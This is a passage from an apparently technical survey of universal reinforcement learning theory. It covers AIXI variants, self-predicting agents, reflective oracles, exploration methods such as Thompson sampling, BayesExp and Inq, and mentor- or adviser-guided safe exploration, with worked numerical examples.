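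But each A is also evidence, and it favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 0.99/0.5. After three As, the estimate for B has risen to 5.8, and the agent tries it. The estimate rose while the agent had taken only A, which could not happen with Rich B and Empty B under AIXI's prior. It rose only because the hypotheses link how often the agent takes B to B's reward. If a third hypothesis also had the agent take B once in a hundred steps, but with a reward of 0, no number of As would change its odds against the first.

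Joint AIXI differs from AIXI only if the prior links actions and environments in this way. If the weight of each joint hypothesis is the product of a policy weight and an environment weight, the agent's own action changes only the policy weights, so its percept predictions are essentially the same as AIXI's.

A joint universal prior also creates a new problem. AIXI's forecasts for its own policy are guaranteed to converge to the truth only if its hypotheses include the process that generates the data. For joint AIXI, that process includes its own choices, which are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

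The test environment is very simple: it has two actions, 0 and 1, and the percept is a copy of the action. AIXI's mixture gives this environment a positive prior weight, so the probability it assigns to the correct percepts never drops below that weight. But for some infinite sequence of actions, the forecasts of joint AIXI's mixture never settle on the right percept, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero.

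Normalisation fixes this by scaling up the mixture's probabilities so that they sum to one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in any deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts, the normalised forecasts converge to the truth whatever the actions are. So the original mixture does not come to expect the wrong percept in the copying environment. It might give 0.6 to the right percept and 0.001 to the wrong one, leaving 0.399 unassigned. Normalisation would then raise the forecast for the right percept to 0.998. An agent that treats missing probability as the probability of death would continue to assign a substantial risk to dying in an environment that only copies its actions.

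The repair seems unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, though this is an open question. Like the guarantee for AIXI, it covers only the actions that someone takes. The harmful sequence of actions cannot be computable, and joint AIXI may never produce it, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would learn to behave well.

Wyeth and Hutter also mention a mixture that combines the two approaches. It turns every joint hypothesis into an environment and updates each one's weight only by how well it predicts percepts. Up to a constant factor, this mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as either AIXI's mixture or the joint one does. In the example with two hypotheses, an agent using it would value B at 9 from the start.

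### Valuing an action by predicting one's own behaviour

AIXI values an action on the assumption that it will choose optimally afterwards. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent that instead predicts what it will do. Self-AIXI has a mixture $\xi$ over environments, which it updates on percepts, and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies, which it updates on its own actions. It chooses

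$$a_t = \arg\max_a\, Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$$

which is the best first action on the assumption that it will then behave as $\zeta$ predicts.

Suppose the agent knows that B gives a reward of 10 but expects, from its record, to go on taking A. With a discount factor of 0.9, B is then worth 5.5, slightly more than the 5 from A, so the agent takes B. That choice is added to the record, and $\zeta$ starts to predict B more often. As the agent comes to expect that it will keep taking B, its estimate for B rises towards 10. Catt and colleagues compare this to MuZero, a game-playing system that trains a network to predict the moves its search will select. In their experiments, an approximation to Self-AIXI did better than a comparable approximation to AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

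They prove that Self-AIXI's value converges on average to AIXI's, as measured by the mixture $\xi$, under three conditions:

- The true environment is in the class of environments.
- Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class of policies.
- The agent is "sensible off-policy", which restricts how badly it may expect to behave after actions it doesn't take.

For the two agents to earn the same reward in the true environment, $\xi$ must also come to predict correctly the results of following AIXI's policy from the situations Self-AIXI reaches. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that Self-AIXI does as well as AIXI, which may itself do badly if its prior is bad.

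### Reflective oracles

The second condition is circular because Self-AIXI's policy depends on its mixture over policies. Adding that policy to the policy class changes the mixture, which changes the policy. Catt and colleagues did not provide a class that contains the resulting agent.

Reflective oracles resolve the circularity of an agent predicting its own actions. An oracle is a hypothetical device that programs can query for answers no ordinary program could compute. A reflective oracle answers queries about programs that use the same oracle, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above one half. A program could query the oracle about itself and then do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly one half, so the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

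Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that such oracles exist mathematically. An agent with access to one can have a policy that its own hypotheses describe, if the agent breaks ties at random. Meulemans and colleagues use this result to meet Self-AIXI's second condition. They also construct an alternative to the oracle, a universal predictor whose hypotheses can include programs that use the predictor.

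At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a version of AIXI with such an oracle may therefore be easier to approximate than exact AIXI. But this agent still has unlimited computing power, so they find it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

### Sensible beliefs about actions not taken

The third condition concerns untried actions directly. Let $\Delta(h)$ be the difference between the best achievable value after a history and the value the agent expects given its predictions of its own behaviour:

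$$\Delta(h) = V_\xi^*(h) - V_\xi^\zeta(h)$$

The proof by Catt and colleagues requires that from some time on

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \sum_e \xi(e \mid h,a)\,\Delta(hae)\right] \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(hae)\right] \quad\text{with}\quad 1+\alpha < \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

where the averages are over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in $\xi$. On the right is the shortfall after the action that the agent takes. On the left is the shortfall after whichever action makes it largest, even if the agent never takes that action. The left side may exceed the right by a factor of less than $1/\gamma$, which allows about 11 per cent when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and about 1 per cent when it is 0.99. So the agent has to expect almost as little misbehaviour from itself after an untried action as after its habitual one.

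Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, a post about agents with reflective oracles, objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". In his example, an agent on an island wants to reach a better one. The agent is an excellent swimmer, so its best plan is to jump in and swim, but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Let A be staying on the island, for 5 per step. Let B be jumping, which pays nothing at once and leads to 10 for ever if the agent swims and 0 for ever if it sinks. If the agent predicts that it would swim with probability $q$, then

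$$Q(B) = 0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 10q = 9q$$

The agent jumps only if $q$ is above 5/9. If $q$ is 0.5, it values B at 4.5 and stays. It would certainly swim if it were in the water, because it would then compare 10 with 0. The agent is right about the environment, and its only error is to underestimate its chance of swimming. Because it never gets into the water, its record never corrects $q$.

The inequality fails in exactly these cases. On the island, the best achievable value is 9, but an agent expects a value of 5 if it plans to stay there, so the shortfall after A is 4. The shortfall after B is $10(1-q)$. The condition requires $10(1-q)$ to be less than $4/0.9$, so $q$ must be above 5/9. The agent is therefore sensible off-policy only if it already expects to swim with a probability high enough to make it jump.

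Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except for some exotic classes of hypotheses. One reason to think so is that a universal predictor generalises. If the record shows the agent choosing the better option in a thousand other situations, then under a simple hypothesis it will do so in the water too, and this could push $q$ close to 1. But under another hypothesis, the agent chooses well everywhere except in the water. Both hypotheses fit the record on land equally well, so their relative weight depends on the prior, just as it did for traps in the environment.

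Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a more transparent one by proving that an agent is nearly optimal if it is nearly certain that it will keep applying its own decision rule in the true environment. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the values of actions it does not take, and he doubts that it is true as stated.

### The embedded best response

An agent can also avoid doubting itself by planning all its later actions, as AIXI does, while still using a joint prior. Meulemans and colleagues call each joint hypothesis a universe, because it describes the agent together with everything around it. Let $\rho$ be the agent's mixture over universes. It contains a self-model, $\rho(a \mid h)$, and an environment model, $\rho(e \mid h,a)$. To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the agent replaces the self-model with $\pi$ and keeps the rest:

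$$\rho^\pi(h_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\;\rho(e_k \mid h_{k-1},a_k)$$

The embedded best response is the policy with the highest value under $\rho^\pi$. On the island, an agent following this policy values jumping at 9 regardless of what its self-model predicts, because it plans to swim. The agent still learns from its own actions, since $\rho(e \mid h,a)$ treats each action as evidence about which universe the agent is in.

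This can provide real information about an untried action. Suppose the agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, with a probability $p$ of cooperation, it values cooperating at $2p$ and defecting at $1+2p$, so it defects. If it knows the copy will do whatever it does, it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates, even if it has never cooperated before. Meulemans and colleagues expect such links between agents to be common, for example among AI systems built from the same base model. They also prove that a universal prior over universes always contains links of this kind, because similar agents can be described more briefly together than separately.

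The environment model has to be defined for every action, so Meulemans and colleagues assume a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the mixture gives every history a positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random satisfies this assumption. This avoids division by zero, but it doesn't make the estimates informative. Suppose every other universe says the agent never takes B. When the agent considers B, it rules out those universes and gives all the weight to the random one, however small its weight was before. If rewards in the random universe are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the agent values B at 5 regardless of B's actual reward.

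As with AIXI, the forecasts converge to the truth for the actions the agent takes, provided that the true universe is in the class. Since that universe includes the agent, meeting this condition again requires something like a reflective oracle. Wyeth raises a related problem about an agent that reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of its next action. The mixture never assigns the other actions zero probability, but he leaves open what happens to the estimates for those actions as their probabilities approach zero.

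An agent that plans all its later actions assumes that it will carry them out. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth prefers an agent that plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions, because it can learn from its record that it behaves badly in such rooms. Wyeth and Hutter have also proposed a modified AIXI that recalculates which actions it really took.

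Suppose radiation in the water around the island makes the agent sink half the time, whatever it decides. Jumping is then worth 4.5, so the agent that doubts itself is right to stay, whereas without the radiation the agent that trusts itself is right to jump. An agent that has never been in the water cannot tell from its record which case it is in.

### Predicting returns without a model of the world

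Kim and Lee remove the environment model as well. Their agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), learns from its own record to predict the return of each action directly. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow the action.

The agent doesn't know an action's return until the rewards that make it up have arrived. Kim and Lee therefore cut returns off after $H$ steps; with a discount factor of 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the weight. They round each return to one of $M$ levels and write it into the history after the action it belongs to, but only at every $N$-th step, where $N$ is at least $H$. These returns form a series, and by the time the agent has to predict the next one, it has seen all the rewards that make up the previous ones. The agent runs $N$ such series side by side so that it can make a prediction from one of them at every step. A Bayesian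 mixture over return-predictors then assigns a probability to each possible return after each action, and the average return under these probabilities is the action's estimated value.

Suppose the agent usually takes A, and a random trial of B gives a reward of 10. The return written after B will be about 5.5, because the agent then goes back to A, compared with about 5 after A. The agent learns to prefer B without representing what B does to the world. As it takes B more often, the returns after B rise towards 10.

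Because these returns depend on the agent's own later behaviour, AIQI can misjudge actions when it learns from another agent's record. Suppose the other agent jumped off the island many times and always sank. The return after every recorded jump is 0, so AIQI will value jumping at 0, even though AIQI itself would swim. AIXI would use the same record to learn about the water, and could then plan to swim if it had other reasons to believe that swimming works. Kim and Lee prove that in some cases of this type, some policy learns to act optimally from another policy's history, but AIQI does not come close to acting optimally.

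On its own record, AIQI eventually stays within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value. The proof makes two main assumptions. First, the class of return-predictors must contain the true one for the agent's own policy. This is the same circular requirement as before, and reflective oracles again provide a way to meet it. Second, the agent must keep exploring at a constant rate $\tau$. The proof also sets limits on the parameters. With rewards from 0 to 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, they are

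$$\tau \le 0.001, \quad M \ge 1{,}000, \quad H = 66, \quad N \ge 104$$

With three actions to choose from, the agent then takes each of the two it does not prefer at most about once in 3,000 steps.

Exploration replaces the sensible off-policy condition used for Self-AIXI. Every action has a probability of at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions, so every finite sequence of actions has a positive probability. When the agent's forecasts of its own future converge, they must therefore become accurate even for actions it rarely takes. The bound on the error grows by a factor of 3,000 for each consecutive unusual action, or 9 million for two. The forecasts for ordinary behaviour must be more accurate by the same factor before the proof gives a useful bound for the unusual sequence, and the proof gives no limit on how long this takes.

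Kim and Lee show that the same method works for Self-AIXI. If Self-AIXI explores at a constant rate, it comes within a small margin of the best achievable value. It doesn't have to be sensible off-policy, but its own policy must still be in the class. On the island, such an agent will eventually jump by chance, whatever it predicts about itself. Once in the water, it swims unless a second random choice makes it sink.

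## What exploration repairs and what it costs

### When a trial is worth its price

Take again the agent that gives B a probability of 0.1 of paying 10 and otherwise expects it to pay 0. Suppose that B is not a trap and that the agent has $m$ steps left. Taking A throughout yields $5m$. If the agent instead tries B once and then keeps the better action, it expects 1 from the trial and 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 from each later step:

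$$1 + 5.5\,(m-1) = 5.5m - 4.5$$

This exceeds $5m$ when $m$ is greater than 9. With 20 steps left, the agent expects 105.5 from trying B and 100 from A alone. The trial still fails nine times out of ten, which leaves the agent with 95. The agent should try B immediately, because each step of delay lowers the expected gain by 0.5.

Trying B helps only because the result can change a later choice. If B's reward could be at most 4, the agent would go back to A whatever it observed, and no number of remaining steps would justify the trial.

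If $p$ is the probability that B pays 10, the trial is worthwhile when $m$ is greater than $1/p - 1$. An agent that starts with $p$ at 0.01 needs 100 remaining steps, compared with 10 when $p$ is 0.1. Planned exploration therefore depends on the prior, and a strong prior belief that B is a trap can rule out trying it.

### Why a Bayesian agent can stop too soon

Hutter conjectured in 2004 that AIXI would eventually perform optimally on average in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property. The key step in his proof is that AIXI at some point stops exploring.

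*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example with an ordinary prior. On the scale used here, A always gives a reward of 5, while B gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 10 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to B always giving 0, and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each possible starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ The discount factor is 0.9.

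At step 0, B already pays with probability 1/4. Trying it once and returning to A after a failure is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 5 = 5.875, so the agent explores. Now suppose that it tries B at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that B will ever pay falls to 1/103. A further trial at any later step is then worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103}\times 4.5 + \frac{1}{103}\times 10 \approx 4.55$$

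The agent takes A from then on, its weights don't change, and it makes the same comparison at every step. If B starts to yield 10 at step 1,000, the agent will keep receiving 5. Its choice is correct under its own prior, because the expected gain from another trial of B is smaller than the expected loss.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, found that approximate AIXI agents stopped exploring early in simulations. The agents moved around a 10 by 10 maze, where a hidden dispenser gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. They received a penalty of 1 for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for each collision with a wall. Over 50 runs, agents with two different priors both practically stopped exploring at about step 150. The agent whose prior left the maze's layout open explored more of it than the agent that was uncertain only about the dispenser's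 location. Both planned only six steps ahead, which may partly explain why they stopped early.

### What an agent can achieve in the limit

Lattimore and Hutter define two standards for an agent that must learn any environment in a class. Let $V_\mu^*(h_t)$ be the best achievable value in the true environment $\mu$ after the agent's history up to step $t$, and $V_\mu^\pi(h_t)$ the value of its own policy. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

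$$V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0$$

An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this shortfall over all steps so far tends to zero. Such an agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps they take up tends to zero.

In the class of deterministic computable environments, no deterministic policy meets the strong standard for any computable discount function. Suppose, for example, that A gives a reward of 5, B gives 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. Taking B three times in a row lowers the value at the start of the run from 5 to at most 0.9³ × 5, or about 3.6. A strongly optimal policy can do this only finitely often, so after some step $T$ it never takes B three times in a row. But another computable environment behaves identically up to $T$ and from then on gives 10 for every B that follows three Bs in a row. Starting such a run there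 is worth 0.9³ × 10, or about 7.3, but the policy never does so because it receives the same rewards as in the first environment.

An agent can meet the weak standard with ordinary discounting. Lattimore and Hutter's agent acts on the first environment in a fixed list that fits its history. At step $n$ it starts a burst of exploration with probability $1/n$, picking actions at random for about $\log n$ steps. Any plan of fixed length eventually comes up by chance in some burst, including any that would refute the agent's current hypothesis in a way that matters for reward. The bursts have to grow because, with a fixed length, the agent would miss opportunities that need a longer run of unusual actions.

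Two further results limit what exploration can do. First, no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal, because some computable environment simulates the policy and rewards only the actions the policy does not take. Lattimore and Hutter note that this environment is about as complex as the policy, so it is a serious concern mainly if the world contains an adversary. Second, even an uncomputable deterministic policy cannot be weakly optimal if the agent becomes more far-sighted with age, so that at step $t$ half the weight it gives to future rewards falls after step $2t$. To find some opportunities, the agent would then have to explore for as long as it has already lived, and doing so regularly would use up a fixed share of its time.

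Randomness avoids the first impossibility result because a random policy, unlike a deterministic one, can take B with a probability that shrinks towards zero and still take it infinitely often. If the probability at step $t$ is $1/t$, the agent takes B about 14 times in its first million steps. If B yields 0, the agent loses about 70 in total reward, which is negligible next to the five million that A yields in that time.

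### Why the trials must never end

If B always gives the same reward, and the agent knows this, one trial is enough to learn B's value. In general, no finite number of trials is enough. When rewards vary at random, the standard error of B's average reward approaches zero only if the agent keeps trying B forever. When the environment can change, the agent can't be certain from past trials what reward B will give later, as in the example where B may start to give a reward at any step.

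The simplest way to keep trying other actions is to explore at a constant rate. If the agent takes B once in a hundred steps and B yields 0, it loses an average of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 per step and always stays at least that far below the optimum. With the parameters given earlier, Kim and Lee's exploring agent loses less than 0.002 per step in exchange for its guarantee.

The cost is of another kind if B is a trap. At a rate of one in a hundred, the agent lasts 100 steps on average. A falling rate postpones the end without preventing it. If the agent takes B with probability $1/t$ at each step $t$ from the second on, the probability that it has not yet done so by step $T$ is

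$$\prod_{t=2}^{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right) = \frac{1}{T}$$

which tends to zero. If the probability is $1/t^2$ instead, the corresponding product tends to 1/2, so the agent has an even chance of never falling into the trap. But it then also has an even chance of never trying B in an environment where B would have paid 10. For independent random trials, the sum of the probabilities decides both questions: if it is infinite, the agent is certain to discover a good B and certain to fall into a bad one.

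### Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq

Random trials of single actions work in finite Markov decision processes, where the same situations recur. In a general environment, they can miss rewards. Suppose that action B gives a reward of 10 only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$ will explore at those steps an expected 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 time in total. Researchers have therefore designed agents that use their beliefs to decide when and how to explore.

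Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the agent's current weights, acts optimally for that environment over one effective horizon, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps that carry almost all the discounted weight. If the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to the hypothesis that B yields 10, it acts on that hypothesis in one draw out of ten. If the hypothesis is false, the agent may keep choosing B for a whole horizon. At a discount factor of 0.9 and a cut-off of 99 per cent, that is 44 steps and 220 in lost reward, while a planning agent would lose only 5.

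Thompson sampling is weakly optimal in all computable environments because the weight of the true environment does not go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and gets to know its best policy well. But the agent ignores the stakes when it draws a hypothesis. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.4 to "B pays 10 for ever" and 0.6 to "B is a trap". A Bayes-optimal agent stays with A. An agent that uses Thompson sampling tries B in the first interval with probability 0.4, and within ten intervals with probability above 0.99, since its payoffs from A don't change the weights.

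BayesExp, an agent Lattimore first described, explores when it expects to learn enough. It measures information as the expected reduction in the uncertainty of its weights. For the agent with weights 0.1 and 0.9, a trial of B is expected to yield 0.47 bits, and another trial of A none. If the most informative plan available is expected to yield more than a threshold that falls over time, BayesExp follows that plan for one effective horizon. If its prior has finite entropy, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so these bursts of exploration become rarer and BayesExp is weakly optimal.

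Information in this sense differs from surprise. Aslanides and colleagues describe agents that seek improbable percepts, and a tile that emits random noise can keep such an agent watching it forever. An agent that seeks information stops seeking the noise because its weights stop changing. In one of their mazes, an information-seeking agent, which gained nothing from reward, found the dispenser, ignored it, and explored more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

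Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, present Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. At each step Inq considers expeditions, which are plans of $m$ steps chosen to yield the most information, including those that would have started up to $m-1$ steps earlier. It takes the next action of each such expedition with probability

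$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\; \eta \times \text{expected information}\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Inq never commits itself to an expedition and has to draw it afresh at every step. That keeps the expected loss small at any moment, and as the remaining information shrinks, the total probability of exploring tends to zero. Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those with randomness, provided that the agent does not become ever more far-sighted.

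The proof sets no time limit. For an expedition of ten steps, each draw has a probability of at most 1/1,100, so the chance of completing the expedition through those draws alone is below 1 in 10³⁰. BayesExp completes such a plan at once, but its value drops each time, so it meets only the weak standard.

| Method | When it explores | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions at a falling rate | by chance | asymptotically optimal in finite Markov decision processes | misses rare opportunities |
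| Thompson sampling | when it draws a hypothesis that favours another action | weak, all computable environments | a whole horizon spent on a false hypothesis |
| BayesExp | when the expected information exceeds a threshold | weak, all computable environments | a whole horizon without regard to reward |
| Inq | by chance, more often when there is more to learn | strong, all computable environments, bounded horizon | long expeditions are extremely rare |

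In practice, Thompson sampling earned less in the mazes of Aslanides and colleagues than approximate AIXI, which has no guarantee of asymptotic optimality. Under each hypothesis, the Thompson sampling agent tried to go to one tile and wait there, but it could not plan a route to a tile more than six steps away. Thompson sampling needs less computation, since it plans with one environment instead of a mixture. The gap narrowed when both agents had 100 milliseconds per action. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that an implementation of Inq outperformed the other asymptotically optimal agents.

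### Destruction through exploration

Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its current position. Once the agent is in a trap, no policy can do better, so its shortfall is zero and it counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out when they introduced the definitions. Cohen and colleagues went further in 2020, proving that under one assumption about the environment, an asymptotically optimal agent is certain to cause every disaster that remains within its reach.

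The assumption, called No Heaven, is that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum. The agent may sometimes receive the highest reward, but there is no point after which it does so almost all the time.

The proof first shows that the agent tries everything infinitely often. Suppose that A gives a reward of 5 and that the agent takes B exactly 20 times. Some computable environment is identical to the true one up to the twentieth B, but gives 10 for ever after the twenty-first. The agent would have the same history in both environments, so in the second its value would stay at 5 while the best achievable value was 10, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any number in place of 20, and for any computable plan of any fixed length in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The proof needs the assumption because, if A already gave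 10 every time, there would be no gap between the two values and so no contradiction.

This hypothetical environment is the opposite of the trap behind the dogmatic prior, because one more trial might lead to a reward of 10 forever. An agent whose guarantee covers all computable environments can't ignore that possibility, however improbable.

For the second step, suppose that a plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time the agent carries it out, and that the opportunity keeps recurring. The agent carries the plan out infinitely often. Its probability of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent, and its probability of surviving every attempt is zero.

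The theorem for strongly optimal agents is therefore that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible when there is no longer a recurring, recognisable situation in which a plan of fixed length has at least some fixed chance of causing it. The result for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker and concerns opportunities that recur in a positive fraction of all steps.

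Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself. They argue that for an advanced agent in the real world this implies a huge loss of ability, just as a person would have to lose access even to pens to be unable to harm themselves. This interpretation can be disputed, because an agent that had fenced off every cliff, so that its chance of a fatal fall shrank steadily towards zero, would also satisfy the definition. The theorem doesn't determine which outcome will occur, or when.

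A better exploration method would not avoid the result, because the proof relies only on the guarantee, not on how the agent chooses its actions. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even in environments where the No Heaven assumption fails. A designer can avoid the result by giving up the guarantee, either by excluding some computable environments in advance or by letting the agent stop exploring. AIXI may stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given their theorem. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested the idea and accepted that he might be missing a great opportunity.

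Garrabrant raises the same difficulty for agents that explore to learn what their own choices cause. In the comments on his post with abramdemski, he notes that an agent that can't be reset will sometimes take irreversible actions while exploring, such as shutting itself off. He suggests that an agent could explore extremely rarely and learn from simulated worlds in which its random draw came out differently. This assumes that the environment doesn't respond to what the agent does in those other worlds. He considers that assumption a poor fit for an agent that is part of its environment. The agent also needs a simulator that is already accurate about B.

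### Learning from a mentor

An agent can leave all exploration to a mentor, who may already know which actions are fatal. Cohen and colleagues propose such an agent, called Mentee. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with some probability it lets the mentor choose instead. That probability rises with the information Mentee expects to gain about the environment and the mentor's policy. Mentee considers mentoring periods of every length, much as Inq considers expeditions.

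In every computable environment, the probability that Mentee asks the mentor provably tends to zero, and in the limit Mentee's value is at least that of the mentor's policy. Both results require that the mentor's policy is among Mentee's hypotheses, that the priors have finite entropy, and that Mentee does not become ever more far-sighted. The mentor does not need to be good at the task. If the mentor usually takes A, sometimes takes B and never touches the trap, Mentee can learn that B gives a reward of 10 and then take B every time, getting more reward than the mentor does.

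For exploration to be safe, the mentor needs to know how to avoid the disasters the designer fears. The two results don't make Mentee's other actions safe. If the mentor never takes B, and Mentee's prior assigns probability 0.6 to "B yields a reward of 10 forever" and 0.4 to "B is a trap", Mentee values B at 6 and takes it without asking the mentor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalisation could destroy the agent this way. The guarantee would still hold, because it compares Mentee with what the mentor could achieve from the same position, and the mentor could do no better in a trap.

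The mentor must also choose based only on the history they can both see. If the mentor could tell at each step whether B was safe from a signal hidden from Mentee, Mentee would see only the times B succeeded and could wrongly conclude that B is always safe. The same confusion arose with the expert who knew where the prize was.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and each tile was a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor avoided the traps and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward on average than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself. It asked the mentor on 6.7% ± 2.5% of steps, or about once in 15.

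The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps, as expected from the theorem. But they had no mentor, so the experiment mainly measures the benefit of having one. Comparing Mentee with an agent that asked the same mentor in a random 7 per cent of steps would have tested Mentee's rule for when to ask.

### Delegating to an adviser

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) aims for a stronger guarantee that counts falling into a trap as a loss. Regret is the difference between the reward the agent collects and what the best policy would have collected from the start. Without help, no agent can keep regret low in every environment. Suppose an agent with no record could be in either of two environments. In one, action A gives a reward of 5 at every step and B is a trap, while in the other B gives the reward and A is the trap. However the agent chooses its first action,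 it has at least an even chance of losing everything in one of the two environments.

The agent can solve this problem by asking a trustworthy adviser once. If the agent knows that the adviser never enters a trap and sees the adviser take A, it can conclude that A is safe and rule out the second environment. The adviser's choice is evidence even before any payoff arrives, so each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and how the adviser behaves in it.

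Kosoy's algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling with a safety check:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis from its current weights and prepares to follow the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking that action in the present state. If so, it takes the action itself.
3. If not, it delegates the step to the adviser and observes which action the adviser takes and what follows.
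4. It discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold.

The adviser must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must have a probability above some $\varepsilon$ of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. If the adviser takes B one time in twenty, the agent may have to delegate about twenty times in a given state before it sees B there. Always delegating would not be enough, because when all actions are safe, an adviser that chooses at random can satisfy both conditions and still earn much less than the best policy.

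On a scale where 1 is the highest possible value, Kosoy bounds the regret by a multiple of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. With high probability, the number of delegations is at most on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Having the agent look 10,000 times further ahead therefore divides the bound on regret by 10 and multiplies the bound on delegations by 10.

The multiple grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. Suppose there are three actions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and Kosoy's unspecified constant and the parameter that measures how bad a non-fatal error can be both equal 1. The bound on regret falls below 1, and so becomes informative, when $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds about 1,200 steps with two hypotheses, or about 60 million with ten. The algorithm may do much better than this worst-case bound, but the proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must adjust the algorithm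 to the discount factor in advance.

| | Mentee | Delegative reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What the guide must know | how to avoid the feared disaster | how to avoid every trap, and in each state an optimal action that it takes with probability above $\varepsilon$ |
| Comparison | with the guide, from the position reached | with the best policy, from the start |
| Environments | all computable ones | finitely many Markov decision processes with finitely many states |
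| Requests for help | probability tends to zero | bounded with high probability |

The stronger guarantee therefore requires a better adviser and a much simpler world. Both methods need a guide who is competent in the situations the agent reaches, but an agent that outperforms its guide may reach situations the guide has never seen.

### Exploring in stages

A less formal proposal replaces the single adviser with a series of increasingly capable learners. A weak learner explores first, in an environment where its limited abilities make a fatal mistake unlikely. Before a stronger learner acts, it studies the first one's observations and uses them to avoid traps that only a learner with its greater abilities could reach. Each later learner does the same.

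If learner $i$ acts for $T_i$ steps and its risk of entering a trap is at most $\varepsilon_i$ per step, the total risk is at most

$$\varepsilon_0 T_0 + \varepsilon_1 T_1 + \varepsilon_2 T_2 + \dots$$

If each stage has 1,000 steps and each step carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, each stage adds a risk of 1 per cent, and ten stages add up to 10 per cent. The total stays bounded over unlimited stages only if the risk per stage falls fast enough. If it halves with each stage, starting from 1 per cent, the total is at most 2 per cent.

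Human upbringing works somewhat like this. Cohen and colleagues describe parents trying to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that mistakes do no lasting harm, so the child may break an arm but not a neck. By the time the protection ends, the child should know enough to recognise the dangers it must not investigate.

The approach depends on each stage revealing the dangers of the next before anyone runs into them. The world may be regular enough for this, since physical laws are the same everywhere, most effects of an action stay local and fade, and small systems often behave like large ones. People can know, for example, that a nuclear war would be a disaster without fighting one. But the universal class also contains environments where the earlier stages give no warning, and for these the bounds $\varepsilon_i$ would be false.

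Past survival is weak evidence that the bounds are true, because a single agent's own record contains no fatal mistakes. A species can learn from such mistakes because its other members survive. Moving from one stage to the next also means replacing the current learner with a more capable program, which is a case of action R.

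## Rewriting one's own code as an untried action

Action R replaces the code that makes the agent's later choices, so the value of R is the value of following a different policy. The agent has to estimate that value from a record that its old code produced.

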